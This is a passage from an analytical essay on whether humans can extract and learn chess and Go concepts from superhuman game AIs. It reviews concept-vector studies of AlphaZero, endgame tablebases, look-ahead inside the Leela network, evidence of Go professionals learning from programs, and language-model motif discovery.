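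A weak network will improve with almost any training from a much stronger one. Schut and colleagues therefore trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the teacher's policy as the answer. According to the preprint's appendix, they drew a random vector and collected prototypes for it in the usual way. The random vector is a good control for the coin-toss problem, because if a concept vector were meaningless, students should learn no more from its prototypes than from those of a random vector.

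The journal article shows results for a student taken from step 16,000 of training. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved significantly more on unseen prototypes of that concept than those trained on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach by self-play. This comparison favors training on prototypes because the teacher supplies good moves that a student would have to discover in self-play.

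Students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, which would be surprising if the prototypes taught only one narrow idea. The prototypes may be better training material in general, perhaps because the best line stands out more clearly in them. But the students improved less on random positions than on the concept's own prototypes, so at least part of what they learned may be specific to the concept.

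The filter removes 97.6 per cent of Schut and colleagues' candidate vectors. Another filter compares each remaining vector with activations from AlphaZero's games and from human games to judge whether the concept is new, and removes 27.1 per cent of them. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first of these filters and 17 or 18 would pass both and be left for people to study.

Such a high rejection rate is expected if the inequalities are easy to satisfy and most solutions mean nothing. This supports the filter, but it also raises doubt about the candidates that passed. A test that wrongly passed one worthless candidate in 40 would leave 25 out of 1,000 even if there were no concepts to find, and the teachability filter left about that many.

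How serious this is depends on how much a student had to improve for a concept to pass, but neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal article gives a figure. Both attribute the 97.6 per cent to the 20 per cent rule for choosing a student, which concerns what the student knew beforehand, not what it learned. The training curves for individual concepts suggest that not all the surviving concepts passed by luck. Repeating the test with new prototypes for each one would be more convincing.

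### Trying the method on known concepts

Schut and colleagues also checked whether their method could find concepts that people already know. They fitted vectors to part of each data set and measured how often the inequalities held in the rest. A random direction would score about 0.5.

| Known concept | What the vector had to rank higher | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | A position with the piece, over one without it | 0.99 | 0.99 |
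| Strategic themes | The chosen rollout over an inferior one, in puzzles on that theme | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Stockfish's concepts | A position in the top 5 per cent for the concept, over one from the rest | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Schut and colleagues took their new concepts from layers 19 and 23 because AlphaZero's games seemed to contain the most that human games lack in those layers. Layer 19 is the last one before the network splits into its two branches, and layer 23 is in the policy branch.

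The result for pieces is not very impressive, because the network's input already marks where each piece stands. But it shows that the solver works and needs little data, often as few as ten positions. The strategic themes also needed only 10 to 25 positions. Needing little data matters for unknown concepts, because a rare idea may have few examples.

The individual scores behind the average for Stockfish's concepts vary widely. The vectors for each player's mobility scored 1.0 at layer 19, while those for material scored between 0.6 and 0.8. One version of White's king-safety score got 0.0 at layer 19 and 1.0 at the three other layers tested. Zero is far worse than guessing, so that calculation probably went wrong.

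The strategic themes are the most relevant test, because the researchers found them the same way as the new concepts, by contrasting rollouts. They tested 14 themes, including open files and knight outposts, with 100 puzzles for each. At layer 19, twelve themes scored 1.0 and two scored 0.9. The average of these scores is higher than the summary figure of 0.92, which may include other settings. Each score is based on only 10 or 20 unseen puzzles.

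A vector could get a perfect score here without representing its intended concept. The chosen rollout is, by construction, the one that AlphaZero's search rates more highly, so a direction that only tracks how well a player stands would be higher along that rollout in nearly every puzzle, whatever its theme. Such a direction probably exists, since McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish's total score quite well from a weighted sum of activations. The vector for "open files" might be a vector for "White is doing well", much as (1, 0) was in the toy network.

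This explanation fits some vectors better than others. If the inequalities include both players' turns, the network rates a position that is good for White as bad whenever Black is to move, so a direction that only tracks how well the player to move is doing would violate about half of them. Schut and colleagues tried both kinds of vector on chess openings, and both scored about 1.00, so the shortcut can't account for all of the results. Testing the vector for one theme on puzzles from another would be a direct check. If it did just as well on those, it would have little to do with its own theme.

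Researchers who study language models have run into the same difficulty. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features, and not only knowledge, can meet the consistency condition that Burns and colleagues use. For example, a rule could count "yes" as the true answer if a question mentions an animal and "no" if it doesn't. Exactly one answer to every question would then count as true, as consistency requires, although the rule has nothing to do with truth. In the paper's experiments, label-free methods sometimes found another prominent feature instead of knowledge.

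In chess, the most prominent feature is likely to be who is winning. But chess has the advantage that researchers can test a direction by measuring what can be learned from its prototypes. The teachability results are therefore better evidence for the new concepts than the accuracy figures for the old concepts are.

### Amplifying a concept

To test whether their vectors matter to the network's play, Schut and colleagues changed the activations and observed what happened to the policy. They replaced the activations z at one layer with

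(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

Here ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the ordinary lengths of the vectors. Their ratio puts v on the same scale as z, α sets the strength of the change, and β scales the part added along v. The researchers chose β = 0.01, so when α is one half, the added part is only 1 per cent as long as what remains of the original activations.

The researchers tested this on the strategic puzzles by counting how often the network's preferred move was among the accepted solutions. Amplifying a theme's vector could improve the network's performance on that theme's puzzles. The improvement was largest for the vectors that had done best on held-out positions, which suggests that the accuracy score measures something about a vector's quality. Strong amplification lowered performance. When the researchers were choosing β using two of the themes, the success rate at layer 23 was 59 per cent with β at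 0.01 and 40 per cent with β at 2.

This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers intervened in the network and its moves improved. It still doesn't show that each vector stands for its own theme. Schut and colleagues compared the altered network with the unaltered one, so a vector for "this is good for me" might have produced some of the same improvement. The formula also shrinks the original activations when it adds the vector, and the shrinking alone could affect the policy. Amplifying a random vector, or one from a different theme, would help separate these effects. The test also covered only concepts that people had already labelled. An unknown concept has no independent set of puzzles with agreed solutions, so the researchers have to rely on the moves AlphaZero itself chooses.

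### Linear vectors and single concepts

Schut and colleagues looked only for sparse, linear vectors, so they don't claim to have found all of AlphaZero's concepts. This limitation is tolerable if the goal is only to learn whether the network contains any new concepts, because missing some doesn't invalidate the ones they found.

The other main limitation that Schut and colleagues acknowledge is harder to dismiss. The method looks for one concept to explain each plan, but a plan may involve several. The queen's retreat to c1 might be good because it brings inactive pieces into play, puts pressure on a weak pawn, and gives Black no quick way to exploit the delay. A single v would have to blend these reasons. A student could still learn something useful from its prototypes, but v would not be a unit of knowledge in the sense they intend.

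The plan may sometimes be arbitrary. In one prototype that the researchers count as a failure of their method, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1 in a position where its own analysis ended in a draw. A grandmaster preferred to move the rook or the king to e1, and many other moves were adequate. The rule about values and visits should have excluded arbitrary choices, but evidently it misses some.

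## The view that superhuman strength is calculation rather than concepts

A grandmaster could learn nothing from AlphaZero's rook move to d1 because many other moves were just as good. Sceptics about concept extraction have a more serious worry, that people can also learn nothing from a move that is clearly best. AlphaZero examines about 80,000 positions a second. A grandmaster usually considers four or five moves and rarely looks further than nine moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. The program may choose the best move just by calculating that the alternatives fail. Or its network may have stored a huge number of small patterns, each useful in a few positions, that no short description covers. Either would make it stronger than people without giving it any idea they could learn.

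The gap in strength is large. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports a series of online blitz games between Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, and a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero. The program started every game without one of its knights and still won 14–2. By the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of about 340 points. A few missing ideas seem unlikely to explain all of that lead, although blitz also gives a person very little time to think.

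An early objection to McGrath and colleagues' preprint was that finding human concepts in AlphaZero is unsurprising, because people invented chess, have studied it for centuries, and often choose the same moves as the program. The concepts also left much of what the network does unexplained, and there is no particular reason to expect the rest to become more human as programs improve. It may become less so. The probes for Stockfish's threats score got worse late in AlphaZero's training, which fits this suspicion but also has the several ordinary explanations discussed earlier. Chess endgames are a better example for the objection.

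### Perfect play with no stated principle

An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with a particular small set of pieces. A program builds it by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards. It marks a position as a win if some move gives checkmate or leads to a position already marked as a loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move leads to a position that the opponent wins. It repeats this until no more positions change. Perfect play then only requires looking up the position after each legal move and choosing the best result.

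We know exactly how the table was made, and no step involved a concept. People can describe many of its moves in familiar terms, such as driving the king towards the edge. But sometimes the winning side moves its king one square in a direction that seems pointless, and the only explanation people can give is that this move wins and the others don't. The reason might be that a king has to be on a particular square twenty moves later.

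A tablebase can play perfectly without concepts because it has an entry for every position it covers. This doesn't prove that AlphaZero plays without them. Its neural network has to choose moves in positions that never occurred in its training, so it must have picked up regularities that extend to new positions. Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that many of the regularities are simple enough for a person to learn.

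### The compressibility argument

The British AI pioneer Donald Michie worked on this problem long before AlphaZero. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), he argued that machine learning should aim for information that its users can understand, as well as information that is more accurate or takes fewer resources to deliver. His later work includes a simple example of how a concept can replace a table.

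A white king, a white rook and a black king can stand on a chessboard in 64³ = 262,144 ways if we ignore the rules. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, note that about a third of these positions are illegal when it is White's turn. A program could store whether each position is legal, but three rules give the same answers. A position is illegal if two pieces share a square, if the kings are next to each other, or if the black king is in check. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can learn these rules in a minute.

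A concept helps a person only if it is much shorter than the list of positions it covers. Suppose that memorising one position and its answer costs k bits, that a concept takes L bits to learn, and that it covers N positions but gets e of them wrong. The concept is worth having only if

L + ek ≪ Nk

Learning a concept and memorising its exceptions can take less effort than memorising every position, but not if nearly every position is an exception.

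Most ways of sorting positions into good and bad have no short description. There are 2^N ways to label N positions good or bad, but fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions of L bits or less. For 100 positions, fewer than one labelling in 500 trillion has a description of 50 bits or less.

A short program that contains the rules of chess and works backwards from checkmate can produce an entire tablebase, so the table, unlike a random labelling, compresses extremely well in a formal sense. But a player can't run that program in her head. To be useful to her, a concept has to be quick to apply as well as short to learn, and the sceptic claims that little of what makes AlphaZero strong meets both conditions.

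A program can sometimes find a short description without help. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe CIGOL, a program by their colleague Stephen Muggleton that learned from examples and looked for new rules that would make its existing rules more compact. The user gave it two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other, first on c4 and d5, then on c5 and d6. CIGOL first suggested a rule that was too broad, which the user rejected. It then invented a relation called "p39", which held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and asked the user for a better name. The user chose "adjacent". People already had this concept, and Michie and Hayes-Michie had deliberately started with an easy case.

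### Two bishops against a knight

Michie and Hayes-Michie were more interested in what they called ultra-complex domains, problems so complex that no effective human concepts for them exist. They thought the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight might be one. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had computed its tablebase, which has about 121 million entries even after removing reflections and rotations of other positions. The tablebase contradicted the endgame books by showing that the bishops win even against a famous defensive set-up named after Kling and Horwitz.

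John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this ending through prolonged work with the database, and the researchers later tested how well he could play it. His 1988 account was titled "Expert against Oracle", where the oracle is the database. According to Michie and Hayes-Michie, he achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master the whole ending. His magazine, *EG*, published detailed descriptions of how to win, and he divided one sample win into five phases.

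Sceptics can point out that Roycroft, a leading expert with access to a perfect oracle, still fell short of mastery. But he understood part of an ending that the researchers had chosen because people might not be able to understand it at all. People also had some skill at this ending before anyone had the table. In *Brace of bishops*, Keene recalls winning it in a 17-hour game at a tournament in Alicante in 1975.

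People also learned from the table that the bishops win. A player can use this when deciding whether to exchange pieces and enter the ending, even if she can't play it perfectly. So a machine with no concepts produced a new piece of chess knowledge that fits in one sentence. Researchers have found rules for recognising potential wins in a few endings with two knights without looking ahead, so parts of other tables can be compressed too.

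Because of Roycroft's result, Michie and Hayes-Michie tried a harder ending, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves, the longest the ending requires, and asked them to describe the main features of the play. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to publish their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had apparently awed the grandmasters. That may be right, but grandmasters have many other reasons not to answer a questionnaire, so the poor response is weak evidence about whether the ending contains concepts that people could learn.

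### Strong play without search

A chess network can play well without search, which counts against the view that superhuman strength comes only from search. Anian Ruoss and colleagues showed this in 2024 with the search-free network discussed earlier, which they trained on Stockfish's evaluations and which plays at about 2,750 Elo. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) had a network from Leela Chess Zero play without search on the website Lichess, where it got lower ratings of 2,306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2,099 in blitz and 2,237 in rapid. Lichess has its own pool of players, so these ratings are not directly comparable with tournament ratings, but they suggest a strong amateur rather than a grandmaster.

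Much of these programs' strength is therefore in the network, which rules out the simplest sceptical position, that all of it comes from search. But neither network alone is clearly stronger than the best people, and the evidence for superhuman play still comes mainly from networks combined with search.

The Ruoss network does not refute the compressibility argument either. It has 270 million parameters, more than twice the number of entries in the tablebase for two bishops against a knight. It can play in vastly more positions than the table covers, so it must have compressed a great deal, but it could still be relying on an enormous collection of patterns. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, mentions a commercial expert system with more than 30,000 rules, which its makers derived from examples because getting them by interviewing experts was not feasible. A person could read any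 one of those rules, but learning them all would be much harder.

Some evidence suggests that the Ruoss network depends on patterns tied to familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports that its strength drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. A person who relied on general principles should lose less strength. The drop shows that the network generalises poorly to these positions. Its patterns may still have a short description, although poor generalisation and patterns that can't be described briefly often go together.

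Sandmann and colleagues also measured how Leela's strength increases across the network's layers. They skipped the layers after a chosen point and used the policy branch to choose a move. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the rating rose from 351 with no layers to 1,117 after twelve and 2,268 after all fifteen. About 60 per cent of the rise came from the last three layers.

Researchers had the most trouble finding human concepts in the late layers of the Ruoss network. This is limited support for a sceptic who might conclude that strength appears where familiar concepts fade, because the layer-skipping test used a different network and is crude. The policy branch learned to read only the last layer's output, so a low rating for an earlier layer may partly mean that the branch can't use the information there.

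### Calculation inside the network

A network without search can still calculate. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the same Leela network on tactical puzzles that it solved and that are hard to solve without considering future moves. Each puzzle has one best line, in which the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs that the network was already using this third move when it chose the first.

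In one experiment, researchers changed a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that affected Leela's answer but had little effect on a weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its activations for one square at one layer with those from the changed position. If Leela then gave the correct move a much lower probability, it had been using the information stored at that square. Replacing the activations for squares where pieces would land on future moves had unusually large effects, even though no piece had moved there yet.

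In another experiment, Jenner and colleagues removed a single connection from one of Leela's attention heads, each of which has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible connections between squares. This connection carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination, and removing it also made the correct first move much less likely. Finally, they trained probes to predict the third move from Leela's activations. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated this on 23,601 puzzles that Leela had solved, the probes were right up to 90 per cent of the time.

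Unlike the probes, the other two experiments show that the network uses this information. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the exact algorithm and that they tested only one line of play at a time. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several possible lines, although its behaviour varied a lot between positions.

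These findings support the sceptic's view. McGrath and colleagues described the network as the intuitive side of AlphaZero's play, but in Leela at least, the network does some calculation itself. Strong play without search may therefore still involve calculation.

Concept vectors are also harder to interpret if the activations contain the moves that a network expects, because a direction that separates good lines from bad ones may then reflect an upcoming capture rather than a general idea. Schut and colleagues' teachability test offers some protection against this, because the student has to improve in positions it hasn't studied, where the calculations differ in detail.

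It is unclear how much of the network's strength comes from look-ahead. The experiments used puzzles chosen because look-ahead was likely to matter, and it may matter much less in a quiet regrouping such as AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1. AlphaZero's network also has a different design from Leela's. The best evidence that AlphaZero's network calculates is McGrath and colleagues' finding that its activations predict checkmate threats one move ahead.

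### When the network looks ahead and still plays the wrong move

Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the correct move but its final output did not. They call these forgotten puzzles. To make it less likely that a middle layer had found the first move by luck, they kept only the puzzles in which the full network found the player's later moves once the correct earlier ones had been played. This left 8,648 puzzles.

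The forgotten moves are usually aggressive. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3 per cent. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate.

The look-ahead still seems to work in these positions. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, cutting the single connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified affected the correct move more than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. In one puzzle, cutting that single connection reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Some information about the solution was available in the network, but something else had more influence on its choice of move.

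Sandmann and colleagues think this something else is a learned preference for safe play. They tested the idea with Stockfish's concepts, including king safety and threats. For each concept, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network favour moves that increase it, then shifted the activations in that direction or the opposite one. The best result came from lowering the weight the network gave to reducing the opponent's threats, with the change applied just before the last layer. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent.

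With the same change, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so the change must have done more than stop it from discarding solutions it had already found. It probably made the network more aggressive generally, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. Random changes of the same kind helped less, so caution is probably part of the explanation, but the 71.7 per cent may overstate how often caution caused the mistake.

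The results give the sceptic another argument, because ordinary search, which is calculation outside the network, corrects the network's mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of them.

But weakening one broad preference that people can describe, "play safe", changed many of Leela's answers to these puzzles. That should not have happened if Leela's play were nothing but calculation and tiny patterns. A sceptic can reply that this preference is an old human idea and that it made Leela play worse in the puzzles. The preference is probably useful in ordinary games, where speculative sacrifices often fail.

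### What a partial summary is worth

AlphaZero might have some ideas worth extracting even if calculation and small patterns could account for most of its strength. Suppose a new idea applies in 5 per cent of positions and raises a player's chance of finding the best move there from 50 to 70 per cent. She would find one extra best move in every hundred moves, or about one every two or three 40-move games. A professional would be glad to have this idea, even if it explained almost none of AlphaZero's advantage over her.

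The idea also need not be easy to put into words. Michie stressed that trained experts can't observe the mental processes behind their own skill, and Michie and Hayes-Michie point out that experts teach apprentices mostly through carefully ordered examples. The value of L in the compressibility argument therefore depends on the learner. A grandmaster may need only a few examples to learn something that would take pages to explain to a beginner. This is a good reason to teach with prototypes, as Schut and colleagues did. The compressibility argument still applies, because the examples are useful only if they help the learner in positions she hasn't seen.

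An experiment could test this directly by having one group of players study prototypes of a concept and another study equally strong moves from a mixture of positions. Both groups would then try unseen prototypes with too little time to calculate much. If the first group did better, and the result was replicated with new players, they would have learned more from the concept than a list of answers. If researchers tried many concepts that weaker networks can learn and none gave people this advantage, the sceptic would have a strong case that people have little to learn. Schut and colleagues' study with grandmasters is a small step towards such a test.

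Testing whether concepts explain superhuman strength requires a different experiment. Researchers could build a program that searches only as much as a person can and judges positions using only a list of concepts short enough for a person to learn. They could then add concepts extracted from AlphaZero and measure how much stronger the program became. If the added concepts took it past the best human players, calculation could not be the whole explanation. If they made no difference, the sceptic would probably be right that the strength comes from calculation, although a few of the concepts might still help people who had overlooked them.

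## The view that new ideas are better learned from play than from internals

Chess players were learning ideas from AlphaZero before anyone had probed its network for concepts. They played through its games and asked why the moves worked. People who hold the fourth view think this is still the better method, because an idea that makes a program stronger must eventually change its moves, which anyone can study. With an open-source program, they can also see its evaluations and the continuations it expects. A researcher who starts from the activations gets a vector of 16,384 numbers and still has to show people positions to teach them anything.

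### The march of the rook's pawn

In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan (2019) approached AlphaZero much as they had approached famous human players in an earlier book. DeepMind had published only ten of AlphaZero's games, but it gave the pair unpublished games and evaluations, and its staff helped them run test positions. Sadler, a grandmaster, then explained the main themes he saw in AlphaZero's play, including outposts, restricting the enemy king, sacrifices for long-term advantage, and "the march of the rook's pawn".

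AlphaZero often attacks by advancing a rook's pawn, one of a player's two pawns at the edge of the board, until it is close to the opponent's king. If Black has castled kingside, White's pawn typically goes to h6, where it can take away one of the king's escape squares. Every strong player already knew that this was possible. AlphaZero showed that it was good more often than people had thought, so the new knowledge is mostly about when to use a known idea.

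Sadler and Regan say that much of AlphaZero's play matches what people had worked out over the past 200 years, and they think this is why people can learn from it. They also acknowledge that AlphaZero could not explain what it had learnt, so the explanations in their book are Sadler's. These explanations may not match what the network computes, but that matters little to a player who wins more games by following them.

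It is harder to show that professionals adopted these ideas. Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta looked for evidence in their paper *AlphaZero Ideas*, whose abstract appears in a 2022 Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title. They conclude that at least one player, the one with the highest classical rating in history, learned and used new ideas from AlphaZero, and that others "may have also done the same". That record holder is Magnus Carlsen, and The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* reports that he called AlphaZero an inspiration for his transformation as a player.

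Marginal Revolution credits AlphaZero with some ideas: advancing the rook's pawn, valuing that pawn more on h6, occasionally moving the queen into the corner, and thinking better of old openings such as the Queen's Gambit. But it attributes very little of the recent improvement in chess to these ideas, and far more to being able to find good opponents online. It also doubts that they explain much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019. That doubt seems reasonable, because one player's results can change for many reasons. Go provides much better evidence, since many professionals changed their play within a few years.

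### Move 37 and what followed

On move 37 of the second game in its March 2016 match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players call this a shoulder hit and normally play it closer to the edge. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it could estimate what people would do. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person playing the same move at 1 in 10,000.

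Schut and colleagues use AlphaGo's move 37 as their main example of machine-unique knowledge. The estimate of how rarely a person would choose the move in that position doesn't quite support this, because a terrible move could have the same probability. Move 37 was remarkable because it was also strong. People could notice it without looking inside AlphaGo, which weakens the claim that studying play keeps people from seeing what only the machine knows.

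Professional Go players took the lesson seriously. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured what happened to professional play. They took more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they asked KataGo, a superhuman Go program, for its own choice and defined the quality of the human move as

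100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both win rates in per cent. A move that gives away three percentage points therefore scores 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before in their records. This point should come later and later as the records grow, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. They then estimated how the quality of these novel moves had changed, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. Relative to other moves before superhuman AI, their estimates come to:

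| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 percentage points and other moves by 0.60. Novel moves were still slightly worse on average, but their disadvantage was much smaller than before. A move can also count as "novel" without containing a new idea, because it may just combine familiar moves in a new order.

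Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent also improved. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, even though 99 per cent of openings are new by move 21. So did the quality of players' replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if they had been played before 2016, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

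These results suggest that professionals learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions, which is what Schut and colleagues require of a concept. The Go evidence also covers millions of moves in serious games, but it doesn't identify any of the ideas the professionals learned. The tests don't fully exclude memorisation either. A player can repeat a memorised sequence in one corner while the rest of the board is new, and may also have memorised a good move that KataGo ranks second.

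### Seeing the moves or seeing the analysis

If people learn from play, it matters how much play they need to see. An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), used the fact that Go players got access to superhuman programs in two stages. After March 2016 they could study AlphaGo's moves. From October 2017 they could also download Leela Zero, an open-source program that showed candidate moves for any position, with the win probability and predicted continuation for each.

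The researchers compared 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals with Leela Zero's choices. On average, the human move had a win probability 3.52 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's choice. This gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory, then narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release. The improvement was in each player's first 50 moves, with no clear change in moves 51 to 140.

South Korean men have to do 18 to 24 months of military service, and players in the army provided a comparison group because they had little or no access to the programs. Players outside the army improved after Leela Zero's release, while the gap for those in the army stayed fairly flat. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's "reasoning processes" and not from its moves alone.

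The comparison is useful but imperfect, because players in the army could enter at most about one tournament a month, so they also had less practice and their results were harder to measure precisely. It is also uncertain when players first had access to a strong AI program. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, date the first public release of such a program for Go to February 2017, eight months before Leela Zero. If some players were already using it, the small gain in the first stage wasn't due to AlphaGo's moves alone, which would make those moves look even less helpful. But new ideas take time to absorb, so some of the later improvement may have been a delayed effect of AlphaGo.

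"Reasoning" here means the analysis on the screen, not Leela Zero's activations, which nobody was reading. The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that seeing the reasoning helped. A reader of his essay replied that strong players benefit from checking the moves they would have played against the program's analysis and seeing how those moves are refuted, and that this may work mainly by giving them many more patterns to learn from. Leela Zero provided both explanations of a sort and unlimited examples chosen by the player, and the study can't separate their effects.

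Either way, the result counts against the simplest form of the fourth view, that watching a strong program's games is enough. It supports a form in which people query the program. A player who uses it to find out why her own move is worse can compare a good line with a bad one, and Schut and colleagues start from a similar contrast when they search for concept vectors.

### Better openings, and fewer of them

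Professionals may also learn from programs in a way that narrows the game. Choi and colleagues studied the standard corner patterns in 69,996 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a quarter of the board. Players had refined these patterns over a very long time so that neither side came out ahead.

The most popular pattern of the AI era had been almost unknown before 2017, and its share soon rose to 18.7 per cent. The patterns most popular before then quickly fell out of use. By the programs' own estimates, the new patterns are fairer to both players. But the four most common patterns, which for many years had made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total, now made up as much as 37 per cent. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as it would if players had gone from using 200 patterns equally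 often to using 20 equally often.

The strongest players changed their play the most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns that players in the top tenth of the rankings started, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that only top players can understand the programs' moves, because the moves come without explanations. Top players may also have changed more because they prepare more thoroughly.

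An eight-move pattern is easy to memorise, so its popularity is weak evidence that players understand it. Players also began to spend less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the opening at home. Some of the change in professional Go is therefore probably copying. The improvement after move 20 is better evidence of learning, though some of it may also come from memorised corner patterns.

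### Searching for motifs with a language model

Most of this learning depends on experts with a lot of time. Press and Golubev (2026) automate part of it in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. Their method, BinProp, uses a language model to write short programs that test a position for a property, called a motif, such as whether the player to move has a passed pawn. BinProp needs an engine's evaluations and continuations, but not its activations.

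It first builds a collection of generally useful motifs. Press and Golubev took 100,000 chess positions in which the player to move was clearly better and 100,000 in which that player was clearly worse, according to Stockfish. The language model proposes a motif f, and BinProp calculates

Δ(f) = share of winning positions where f is true − share of losing positions where f is true

Being ahead in material, for instance, is true in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, so Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp discards a motif if Δ is one point or less. If more than 70 per cent of the winning positions with a new motif also have an existing one, BinProp replaces the existing motif if the new one has a higher Δ, and otherwise discards the new one. The language model receives feedback on its failures and tries again, for a total of 100 rounds.

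To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp has Stockfish play several plausible continuations after each move. It then checks how often each motif is true after the better move and how often it is false after the worse one, and takes the lower rate as the motif's fit. The motifs with the highest Δ × fit become the explanation, which the language model puts into ordinary English.

### Testing whether an explanation carries over

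A motif can separate two sets of positions without explaining why one set is better. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, Black has a pawn on d6 in every position that follows the better move and in none that follows the worse one, but the pawn has little to do with why Black is better. To catch such cases, they follow the play after the better move for a while and then have the player make a weaker move that throws away the advantage. The resulting positions, which they call nearby negatives, look much like the good ones. The pawn is still on d6 although the advantage is gone, so the motif fails the test.

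The researchers tested explanations on 100 positions from master games. For each, the language model saw four positions that followed the better move and four that followed the worse one. They then scored its motifs on eight new positions of each kind and eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, scored 3.1 per cent on average when simply asked for motifs. With BinProp it scored 29.6 per cent, the best result of the eight models tested. BinProp improved the scores of all eight models, and did so again in Go, where Fable 5 went from 15.9 to 31.4 per cent.

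A motif that labelled each position "true" or "false" arbitrarily would score about 35 per cent on average, which is higher than Fable 5's best chess score. It would be right about half the time in each of the three groups of eight positions, and the score is the lowest of the three results. Sensible motifs can do worse because they tend to fail on a whole group at once. A motif that is true of the good positions is often true of all the nearby negatives too, which gives it a score of zero. BinProp would normally reject the arbitrary motif at the start, since its Δ would be close to zero. A score of 29.6 per cent therefore does not mean that BinProp explained three moves in ten, but the scores are still useful for comparing meaningful motifs.

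As further evidence that a higher score is meaningful, Press and Golubev used sets of ten motifs to judge which of two continuations was better. The sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66). They also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players, none of them grandmasters, without telling them which came from BinProp. The players preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9, so they may have had no real preference. Press and Golubev didn't test whether the players learned anything from the explanations.

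Most of the motifs are familiar. A lead in material appears in most of the models' collections, and so does having both bishops. A few motifs are stranger, such as one that counts material only in a block of squares in the centre and another that compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. These might be new as formulas, but there is no sign yet that they would help a player. In Fable 5's collection, the most successful in chess, 19 of the 20 motifs combine several ideas, so the same motif can be true for different reasons in different positions. It isn't obvious that such a motif, or a concept vector, is a single unit of knowledge.

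Press and Golubev test whether a motif distinguishes good positions from bad ones. They make no claim about how the engine reaches its decision, and it could choose a move for a different reason. This limits what researchers can learn about a network from BinProp, though a player may be satisfied with a reliable motif wherever it comes from.

### Rules that are readable but not useful

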